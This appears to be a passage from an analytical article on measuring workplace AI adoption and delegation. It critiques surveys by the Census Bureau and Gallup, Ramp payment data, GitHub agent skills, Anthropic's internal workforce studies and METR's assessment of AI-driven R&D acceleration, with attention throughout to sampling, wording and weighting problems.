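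Some results for small groups are hard to believe. The survey puts AI use among laundry and dry-cleaning workers at 49%. Bick and colleagues suggest that such jobs also involve planning and communication. That is a reasonable explanation for computer repairers and special education teachers, whom they also mention, but for laundry workers a small sample, careless answers or wrongly recorded job titles seem more likely. Rates of zero also need caution, because the published lists include tasks with as few as 20 respondents. If 5% of workers used AI for such a task, a sample of 20 would contain no users more than a third of the time.

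Other errors probably make AI use look too low. Besides overlooking AI built into other software, workers may hide use that their employer forbids. If they do so mostly in hospitals and banks, concealment would explain part of the low adoption reported there.

The limit of ten tasks leaves out AI use in the rest of the job. The relative frequency of the tasks shown correlates at 0.88 with a benchmark based on full O\*NET lists and official employment data, so the selection doesn't seem to distort the broad mix of work. But people may use AI more or less for the tasks left out. A nurse, for example, might use it mainly for an administrative chore too minor to reach her top ten. O\*NET's lists also can't include tasks that AI has only just created, such as supervising agents.

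The survey's greatest limitation for economic purposes is that it records how long people use AI in total and which tasks they use it for, but not how long they use it for each task. An analyst who asks AI for one headline and another who has it draft the whole report both count as using it to prepare reports. If the same people kept using AI for the same tasks but had it do more of each one, the adoption rates wouldn't change.

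### A second survey

In the U.S. Census Bureau's March 2026 household survey, about 55% of workers said they had used AI at work for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). This is ten percentage points higher than the Real-Time Population Survey's May figure, but the Census Bureau defined AI more broadly, giving examples that included voice recognition and machine learning. A list of tasks may also remind people of uses they would otherwise forget.

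Survey results depend even more on how recently or how often people must have used AI to count as users. Of the workers who had used AI on the job, 30% hadn't done so in the previous week and 24% had used it every day. Gallup asked about frequency in another large survey, reported in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

| Survey | What counts as use | Share of workers |
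|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | Any of 11 tasks | 55% |
| Gallup, first quarter of 2026 | At least a few times a year | 50% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | Uses generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | At least once in the last week | 39% |
| Gallup, first quarter of 2026 | At least a few times a week | 28% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | Every day in the last week | 13% |
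| Gallup, first quarter of 2026 | Daily | 13% |

The Census Bureau's weekly and daily rates here come from multiplying its 55% by the shares of those users who use AI weekly or daily. The two surveys agree on daily use despite their different methods. Much of the apparent conflict between national surveys therefore comes from what they count as use. For tracking change, a question about use during a fixed period is safer than "do you use AI?", which occasional and constant users can both answer yes to.

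The Census Bureau's 11 tasks are mostly basic activities, much like the generic categories that are common in chat records. The most common use was searching for information or technical help, at 37% of workers, followed by writing and generating ideas, at 32% each. Searching and writing resemble the largest categories in Microsoft's and OpenAI's records, which are gathering information and editing documents. The Census figures are shares of workers rather than chats, so they aren't directly comparable with those records. But they support the view that surveys and usage records disagree partly because they divide the same work in different ways.

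## What do firms report and pay for?

Firms are more likely than workers to know what AI they use and what it costs. Workers can't report on AI that their employer uses without involving them, such as a system that answers a clinic's phone, and few know what it costs. Statistical agencies ask firms whether they use AI, researchers ask executives what difference it has made, and payment companies record what firms buy.

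### The Census Bureau's two-weekly survey

The main official source in the US is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel in turn every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers all sectors except farming but leaves out businesses with no employees, such as people who work alone for themselves.

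The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* says that answering is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. From November 2025 to February 2026, the bureau added a longer set of questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded in that period, roughly 10% of those surveyed. A two-week round brings in about 20,000 responses. If respondents were a random sample, a national rate of 25% would have a margin of error of only about ±0.6 points.

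The 90% of businesses that don't answer are a bigger worry. If 25% of respondents use AI but only 20% of nonrespondents do, the true rate is 20.5%, and surveying more businesses at the same response rate wouldn't reveal the error.

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of US businesses used AI, according to Kent Applied, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. In May the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14% in retail.

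The bureau also asks whether businesses expect to use AI in the next six months, and the answers have become more accurate. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared them with later use in a working paper described by TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The expected and actual shares nearly matched by the last quarter of 2025, when more than a fifth of businesses expected to be using AI six months later and just over 21% were. Steady growth is easy to predict, though, so this doesn't show that firms would foresee a sudden change.

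### Three versions of one question

The Census Bureau has worded its AI question in three ways, each covering the previous two weeks. Willison traced the changes. The rates below come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) and Kent Applied.

| First asked | What the question covers | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% at first, about 10% by late 2025 |
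| 17 November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% at first, 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The 2025 change affected some industries far more than others. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% of manufacturers to about 12%. Presumably the original question missed many manufacturers that used AI in the office but not in production. The bureau had intended to exclude minor uses such as drafting emails.

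Changing a survey question can also make it hard to tell whether an earlier trend was real. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of Census data from the investment firm Apollo seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison's version of the chart showed the rate falling from around 14% to 12% for firms with at least 250 employees. Two months later, the Census Bureau replaced the question with a differently worded one. Under the new wording, the rate for these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, which makes a lasting decline in AI use unlikely.

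The 2026 change followed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The question still mentions the old name but now includes more concrete examples, such as customer service agents and forecasting. By early December, 13.9% of businesses said they didn't know whether they used AI, compared with 10% to 11% at the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

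The bureau questions the same panel every 12 weeks, so any effect of the new wording on the adoption rate might appear as an unusual change over that interval. The rate rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points over 12 weeks in the first two surveys with the new wording, compared with 2.1 to 3.2 points in the four surveys before them. The new wording therefore seems to have made little difference overall, although the strange name may have discouraged some firms from answering yes while the clearer examples prompted others to do so.

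UK surveys have similar problems. Coyle and Poquiz compared two official surveys, one by the Office for National Statistics in 2023 and one by the government's technology department in 2024. Almost the same share of firms were using or testing AI (20% and 19%), but 60% of firms in the first survey and 51% in the second said that AI was not applicable to them. The UK rate for 2023 isn't directly comparable with the US rate of 3.7%, which is about a fifth as high, because the UK figures include firms that were only testing AI, and Coyle and Poquiz used raw counts of responses without weighting them to match the population of firms. The latest UK government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), also covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much firms spend on it.

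### Counting firms and counting workers

The headline BTOS rate weights every firm equally, so a café with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. The example below combines Allen's figures for the size of US firms with Willison's adoption rates for October 2026. The rate for the smallest size class is an approximate average of the rates for several narrower size classes.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
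|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 95% | 26.6% | 23% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The average of the last column is 23% when each class is weighted by its share of firms and 34% when it is weighted by its share of employment. The gap is wider in the official rates, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports as 18% by firm and 32% by employment for November 2025 to January 2026. One reason is that AI use keeps rising with firm size above 250 employees, reaching 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

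Weighting explains only part of the disagreement between surveys. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, firms that had adopted AI accounted for 78% of the labour force, 60 points above the Census figure of 18%. Switching the Census figure to employment weights closes 14 points of that gap. Allen suggests that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are the biggest cause, but he also reports that the Atlanta figure is still 69.4% when each firm in the sample counts equally.

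That sample heavily overrepresents large firms, and the questions also differ. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list of seven technologies that includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. The figure for text generation with language models alone is 54%. A list may remind executives of uses they would overlook if asked a single question about AI. The 1,032 executives who responded may also run firms unusually interested in technology.

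### Use that the respondent doesn't know about

The person who fills in a business survey may not know what colleagues do. In the Census Bureau's longer questionnaire, 23% of firms said that their workers used AI for work tasks, but only 18% said that the business used AI in any of its functions. So at least 5% of firms reported that their workers used AI but did not count the business as a user.

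Respondents probably miss much more than that. Firms that reported AI use by their workers accounted for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, roughly the same share of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if nearly everybody at those firms used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did. The worker survey includes government employees and the self-employed, and it may overstate use, but neither seems enough to explain the match. More likely, many employers don't know how much their staff use AI.

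A yes is also a poor measure of how deeply a firm uses AI. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Of those whose workers use generative AI, 85% report using it for writing or editing, but 65% report using it for no more than three kinds of task. Two-thirds of firms that use AI say it only helps with tasks and doesn't replace or create any. Bonney and colleagues report that, of the firms that have replaced tasks, 71% say they have replaced only a small number.

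### What executives say about jobs and productivity

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and everyone else reported no change. These are presumably percentages of businesses that used AI, because only about 5% of all businesses used it in the first period, slightly less than the 5.4% that reported an effect. They are also percentages of firms, not jobs, so a bank that cut 5,000 jobs would affect the result only as much as a shop that cut one.

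The average may hide a difference between firms that use AI lightly and those that use it heavily. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reductions in employment were more common among firms that used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations to suit it. After accounting for those two factors, AI use by individual workers was not significantly linked to reductions in employment. If more firms start using AI heavily, their past answers may not predict future ones well.

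In the largest executive survey, by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI so far on employment or on productivity, measured as sales per employee. The researchers worked with the central banks of the US, the UK and Germany and an Australian university. They collected responses between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly from chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers.

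They expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. These predictions are consistent, since producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person. Almost half of that gain would come from employing fewer people. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

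Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports that in a revised version from October, executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years and would add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The average could be 0.2 points even if nine in ten firms saw no effect, as long as the remaining tenth gained about 2 points a year.

An executive knows how many people the firm employs and whether she cancelled a round of hiring because of AI. AI's effect on productivity is harder to detect because sales per employee also depend on prices, demand and the mix of products. If sales per employee normally change by 5% from one year to the next, she could not pick out a gain of 0.2 percentage points from the accounts. When an executive reports that AI had no effect on productivity, the effect may therefore have been too small to notice.

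Firms can also overlook AI's effects on employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) linked Denmark's official survey of firms' IT use to monthly payroll records. By late 2025, employment at firms that had first used AI in 2023 was 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at firms that hadn't adopted it. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, and resulted from slower hiring, not layoffs. In a firm that would otherwise have grown to 80 people, an 11% gap means about nine people were never hired, and the director could easily report that AI had eliminated no jobs.

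The Danish result doesn't prove that AI caused the slowdown. Firms choose when to adopt AI, and those that adopted it in 2023 may have already planned to hire less or faced a weaker market. But the result is a good reason not to treat executives' answers as proof that nothing has happened.

Executives can also overstate AI's benefits. Allen points out that senior leaders may feel pressure to present AI as a way to improve efficiency. According to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Their three-year forecasts should therefore be trusted less than their six-month forecasts of whether they will use AI, which researchers have been able to check.

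### What card and invoice data show

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. The best-known source in the US is the AI Index from Ramp, which provides software for managing business expenses. Ramp estimates the share of its customers that have adopted AI from their payments to AI companies. That share rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, according to Goldschlag. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that it was above half by September.

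The St. Louis Fed's article describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers. The Census rate for the same month was about 24%. Goldschlag warns that Ramp's figures can't show national trends without reweighting to match the population of firms. Growth in the index could also reflect a change in who uses Ramp.

Ramp also has a commercial interest in reporting fast-growing AI spending, because such reports bring it publicity and may persuade firms that they need software to control that spending. The figures may still be accurate, but Ramp can choose which statistics to publish and can stop publishing them when they no longer help its business.

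The index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. It also counts a firm with one cheap subscription as an adopter, the same as a firm that spends millions. Payment data are more useful when they show what firms stop buying. Goldschlag cites a study of Ramp's data in which businesses that relied more on online freelance marketplaces spent less there as they spent more on AI. That is better evidence of AI replacing paid work than an adoption rate, though the firms may have had other reasons to use fewer freelancers.

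### Revenue and prices

AI companies' revenue covers all their paying customers, so it avoids the problem of an unrepresentative sample. But it is an imperfect measure of work because much of it may come from households, and adding up companies' revenue can count the same money twice. If a law firm pays $10 for a contract-checking tool, and the tool's maker pays $6 to the company that runs the underlying model, the two sellers together report $16 in revenue, although the law firm spent only $10.

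Revenue also combines price and quantity. AI companies usually charge software developers per token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $2 while customers use five times as many, revenue stays the same even though the models process five times as much text. Revenue can rise without more useful work, for example when an agent uses more tokens to do the same job. Allen notes that research on the price and quantity of tokens is still early.

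A million tokens from a better model may be worth far more than a million from an older one, so even perfect data on tokens wouldn't measure their value. Statisticians normally adjust prices for improvements in quality, but Coyle and Poquiz explain that this is difficult when a system keeps improving while its price stays the same. They add that existing surveys usually lump AI purchases in with other software. The US plans to ask firms about their AI expenses in an annual survey, but the results will arrive late.

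Free use adds nothing to revenue directly, so revenue doesn't measure how much value free users get. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures of about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers and 400 million weekly users, which means about 4% of users were paying.

### What a payment proves

When a firm pays for AI, somebody who controls a budget expects it to be worth at least the price. The benefit needed to justify that price can be small. A $30 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves half an hour a month for an employee who costs $60 an hour. The firm would pay the same $30 even if the actual benefit were many times larger.

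Larger sums are more likely to reflect what firms expect from AI. Orrell reports that, in the October revision of the executive survey, a sub-sample of US executives expected AI-related spending of about $2,000 per employee in 2026. A productivity gain of 2% would cover this for an employee who costs $100,000 a year. Yet executives put AI's contribution to productivity so far at 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 0.6% over three years. Many firms therefore seem to be paying for benefits they haven't yet seen. The comparison is rough because a few heavy spenders may raise the average, some of the money may go on equipment or training that lasts for years, and the productivity estimate also includes other executives.

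A firm may also pay because it is trying a product out or is afraid of falling behind its competitors. If the seller prices the service below cost to win customers, the payment doesn't even show that the benefit exceeds the full cost of providing it. Renewals, especially after a price rise, are better evidence than first purchases because the buyer has some experience of the product. Charges based on use are more informative than a fixed fee, which a firm pays even for employees who never log in.

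Company accounts offer a rough check on whether AI spending has paid off. Orrell reports that Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500. Several of the seven sell AI or the computing power behind it, so part of their extra revenue is other firms' AI spending. The flat results at the other 493 are a reason not to treat that spending as value already produced. However, a benefit of 1% or less would be hard to see in such broad averages, and competition may lead firms to pass some of it on to customers as lower prices.

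## How can we tell that work has been handed over to AI?

A firm's payments don't show who does the work, and records of AI use often don't either. Suppose a paralegal asks an AI system to summarise a contract, decides she can't trust the summary and reads the contract herself. She would have handed over the work if she had instead forwarded the summary to a client unread. The stored conversation may look exactly the same in both cases, and a classifier would label both as automation.

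*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) gives two reasons why chat logs are weak evidence of reliance. A prompt takes so little effort that the user may only be experimenting. Sessions also don't match tasks, because one task can take several sessions and one session can cover several tasks.

Some other evidence is harder to produce without delegating. People rarely write standing instructions for an agent unless they expect it to do the same job again. If programmers merge an agent's code (add it to the shared version of a program) without rewriting it, they are relying on it. Long agent hours suggest that people leave agents to work alone. The most informative measure may be human attention per unit of output. Suppose a team used to spend 800 hours a month on 100 changes to its software, and with agents it spends 900 hours a month directing and checking 300 changes. Attention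 per change has fallen from eight hours to three. It would also fall if people stopped checking, so this measure is useful only alongside the rate at which the changes later fail.

### Instructions that people publish for agents

Lee and colleagues studied agent skills, a type of standing instruction. Each skill is a text file with a procedure for an agent to follow and a short description of what the skill does and when to use it. The team started with 3.8 million skills that other researchers had collected in July 2026 from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They removed duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve, files with very short or non-English descriptions, and files that GPT-4o mini judged unrelated to work, which left 887,568 skills.

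To match the files to occupations, they used a small language model that converts a text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every file's description with each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks. A task's score is its average similarity to all the files, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by their importance to the job:

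Scoreⱼ = Σₜ wⱼₜ × (1/N) Σₛ sim(t, s)

Here *wⱼₜ* is the weight of task *t* in occupation *j*, *N* is the number of files, and sim(*t*, *s*) is the similarity between the task and file *s*.

Computer programmers scored highest at 0.191, with management analysts at 0.185 and technical writers at 0.172. Roofers scored 0.058, and oral surgeons scored lowest at 0.041. The ranking correlates at 0.56 with the index of what AI could learn through reinforcement learning and at 0.47 with the Eloundou score that gives full credit for extra software, but at only 0.26 with recorded Claude use. Lee and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to write instructions only where AI can do the job reliably, but will chat with it about anything.

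These scores may reflect how tasks are worded more than how much work has been handed over to AI. The formula averages similarity over all the files, so an occupation's score depends on how closely its tasks resemble the typical file, and hardly at all on how many files deal with them. Suppose 1% of the files, nearly 9,000, are about checking invoices and have a similarity of 0.8 to that task, while the rest have a similarity of 0.1. The task would score 0.107. A task that no file deals with could score higher if its wording were slightly closer to that of software documentation, giving it a similarity of 0.12 to every file. This may be why industrial production managers came seventh out of 748 occupations. It might also explain why the scores resemble exposure scores, which are also based on task descriptions. Counting the files that closely match each task would be a better test of delegation.

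The results also provide little evidence for or against an older forecast. Lee and colleagues compared their high-scoring occupations with those that Frey and Osborne considered at high risk of computerisation in 2017. Of the occupations in either group, 33% were in both, which Lee and colleagues describe as a sharp difference. But if each group contains half of all occupations, chance alone would produce an overlap of one-third, so the two rankings seem unrelated rather than opposed.

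Better-paid occupations score higher among those that require a bachelor's degree or less but lower, even after adjusting for exposure, among those that require a master's degree or more. Doubling the wage goes with a rise of about 0.025 at bachelor's level and a fall of about 0.013 at master's level. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly trained professionals may find their work hard to specify in advance, or may prefer not to write it down for a machine. However, five of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are medical and dental professions that require a doctorate, such as dermatology and prosthodontics, so part of the pattern may be due to people in these well-paid professions working with their hands.

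Despite the study's title, its data can't show who delegates because, as with chats, the task doesn't reveal the person's occupation. People may also publish files that nobody uses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub overrepresents technically skilled early adopters, so they treat the index as a measure of early activity, not of adoption across the workforce. They got similar results from about 53,000 skills on a marketplace run by Manus, which makes AI agents, but the marketplace's users are probably enthusiasts too. Companies' own instructions for processing invoices or handling complaints would be more relevant to jobs, but they usually stay private.

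Coding agents also leave traces in public code. In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. A project with a single contribution from an agent counts as much in this figure as one that agents wrote entirely. The share of commits (saved sets of changes) made by agents would better measure delegated work, although agents may split the same work into more commits than a person would.

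### Agent hours at Anthropic

Inside a company, researchers can link agents' activity to staff, output and hiring. Anthropic's first large study of itself, in August 2025, relied mainly on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 people, though it also looked at usage data. Its October 2026 study, by Wilmers and colleagues, combined 17 interviews with employment records, usage logs, output figures, calendars, internal messages and scorecards from hiring decisions, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report.

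The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours in August covers only interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, and not those that run entirely on their own. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organisation. News reports give either March or May as the month when agents first worked more hours than people. The March date includes agents that run on their own, so the May date may cover only interactive ones.

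Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Summaries describe the ratio as one of working hours, but if it included this waiting, six agent hours would contain only 1.2 hours of work. Doubling the agents' speed would make a session only 10% shorter if people took as long as before to respond.

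Employees can't read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long it would take one person to read a week of their agents' output, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
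| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent 40 hours doing nothing but reading could get through about 9% of the output. This is good evidence that engineers leave a lot of work to agents without following each step, but it doesn't show that they rely on everything the agents produce. They may discard much of it, and nobody needs to read every intermediate note to judge a finished program. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so it may be sensible to leave agents waiting much of the time.

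People spend more of their effort managing agents, for example by writing instructions for a group of them or having one check another's work. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and it was 29% in the infrastructure group. Sessions vary in length and people also work outside them, so the 22% is not a share of employees' time, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) describes it as one. Time in meetings also rose, by 20% for the median employee and by 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone, partly because the company grew.

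### Who wrote the code and who led the research

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged, according to Tom's Hardware. In a securities filing in October, it put the share for September at over 90%. "Wrote" here means that Claude produced the text while an engineer directed and reviewed the work. We can't tell from these shares alone whether Claude replaced human coding or added to it, because total output rose as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. If people wrote nearly 20% of that, they wrote nearly 1.6 times as much as before, though the true figure may be much lower.

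Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a more direct measure of delegation than a share of code, because it concerns who was in charge of a piece of work. It is also harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a piece of work, how much weight to give it, and whether a person who chose the question but not the method led it.

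The company's figures differ in how much judgement they involve and in who exercises it:

| Figure | How Anthropic produces it | Who grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Six agent hours per employee hour | Compares logged agent time with staff hours | Nobody grades the work |
| Over 90% of code | Attributes contributed code to Claude or people | Engineers review code, but the figure doesn't grade its value |
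| 22% of sessions on meta-work | Classifies summaries of chats | Anthropic |
| 26% of research led by Claude | Rates who led the work | Anthropic's own models |

The 26% figure most needs outside checking. The models that rate the work come from the same company as the models that do it, and a newer rater might apply a looser definition of "led" than its predecessor. Moderate grading errors wouldn't erase a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change in definition could. Researchers could test for this by having people who didn't do the work rate a random sample from February and August without knowing the dates.

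### Fewer junior technical hires

If Anthropic has handed over to AI work that junior staff used to do, junior staff should make up a smaller share of its hires. Since early 2025, their share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. Advertised openings for junior technical roles dropped sharply after December 2025.

These figures are shares, and the company tripled in size over the past year. Even if technical staff had only doubled, say from 100 to 200, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 28. The figures therefore show that Anthropic's growth favours experienced people, not that its junior staff lost their jobs.

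AI probably explains some of this. 腾讯科技 reports that in an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments. He says Claude now does much of that work, which makes intuition about what to try more valuable. But the company has also become famous and may soon list its shares, so it can attract more experienced applicants than it could in early 2025. Comparing it with an equally attractive employer that uses few agents would help separate the two explanations, if such an employer exists.

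### METR's outside assessment

Agent hours and code measure activity, whereas METR tried to find out whether Anthropic's product, more capable models, was improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

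METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

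When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The confidence interval around 1.9 doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because it reflects only one choice of data and method.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that this is very uncertain. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but they think factors other than AI probably influenced it in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would run at 1.2 without AI's extra help, so that help makes it about 1.7 times as fast. If the rate rose only to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. Both estimates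 leave out any help AI already gave in the earlier period.

An effect of 1.7 would be consistent with what Anthropic said in August. In its public Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the effect exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already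 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms which evidence they affected. It also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Accepting the estimate therefore means relying largely on METR's judgement. That judgement is still better evidence than Anthropic's own, partly because METR has criticised the company before. In a review of an earlier Risk Report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, broad questions and framing.

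The assessment uses tasks with clear answers, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic has become better at choosing research directions, or how much research its staff could leave entirely to Claude.

### Why activity can rise faster than value

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The size of the gain it implies depends on what research requires besides code. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold rise would mean coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line were as good and as concise as before, though he stresses that colleagues disagree with him.

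A simple model shows how eight times as much code could lead to between two and three times as much research output. Suppose output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as ideas and computing power, so that it is proportional to the square root of their product. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The argument depends mostly on the condition about the quality of each line, and later figures cast doubt on that condition. According to Anthropic's October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. In the same model, this would mean that researchers' output had grown 6.7 times. The two code figures have different baselines, but researchers' output is unlikely to have more than doubled again in a single quarter. It is more likely that a line of code now represents less work.

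Agent hours can increase without a matching increase in useful work. Agents can write longer programs than necessary, or make several parallel attempts when people keep only one. They can also do extra work of low value because requesting it takes almost no effort. One Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. When an employer encourages the use of AI for its own sake, agent hours are weaker evidence that the work was worth doing.

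Wilmers and colleagues have better evidence than the totals. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new tools. They also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the adopters began adding much more code, and that people deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. This makes it less likely that agents just produced a lot of broken code. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and may have done so as they started projects that needed a lot of code. Also, a working feature that nobody uses may never be deleted. Anthropic accepts that more code isn't necessarily better or more valuable to the business, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

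Sales per representative and contracts processed are closer to measuring value, but growing demand can raise them too. Demand for Claude has grown so fast that each representative would probably have closed more sales even without an agent. A firm with steady demand would provide a clearer test.

### How far Anthropic can stand for other firms

Anthropic is useful to forecasters because it adopts its own models early and uses them heavily. Its staff know the technology unusually well, much of their work is software that a computer can test, and the company presumably pays less for agents than outside customers do. A hospital or a construction company with the same models would have more work that agents can't do, and more rules about the work they can do.

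Rapid growth also affects what happens to people whose tasks are delegated to AI. When Claude took over writing short texts for Anthropic's website and products, the design team that had written them moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to move between departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. A company that isn't growing has fewer new jobs to offer, so delegating the same amount of work could lead to layoffs there.

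Anthropic sells the product, and it published the October figures while preparing to list its shares. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing. This is a reason to give more weight to results that depend less on Anthropic's choices, such as METR's estimate, though Anthropic also controlled the access and redactions for that estimate.

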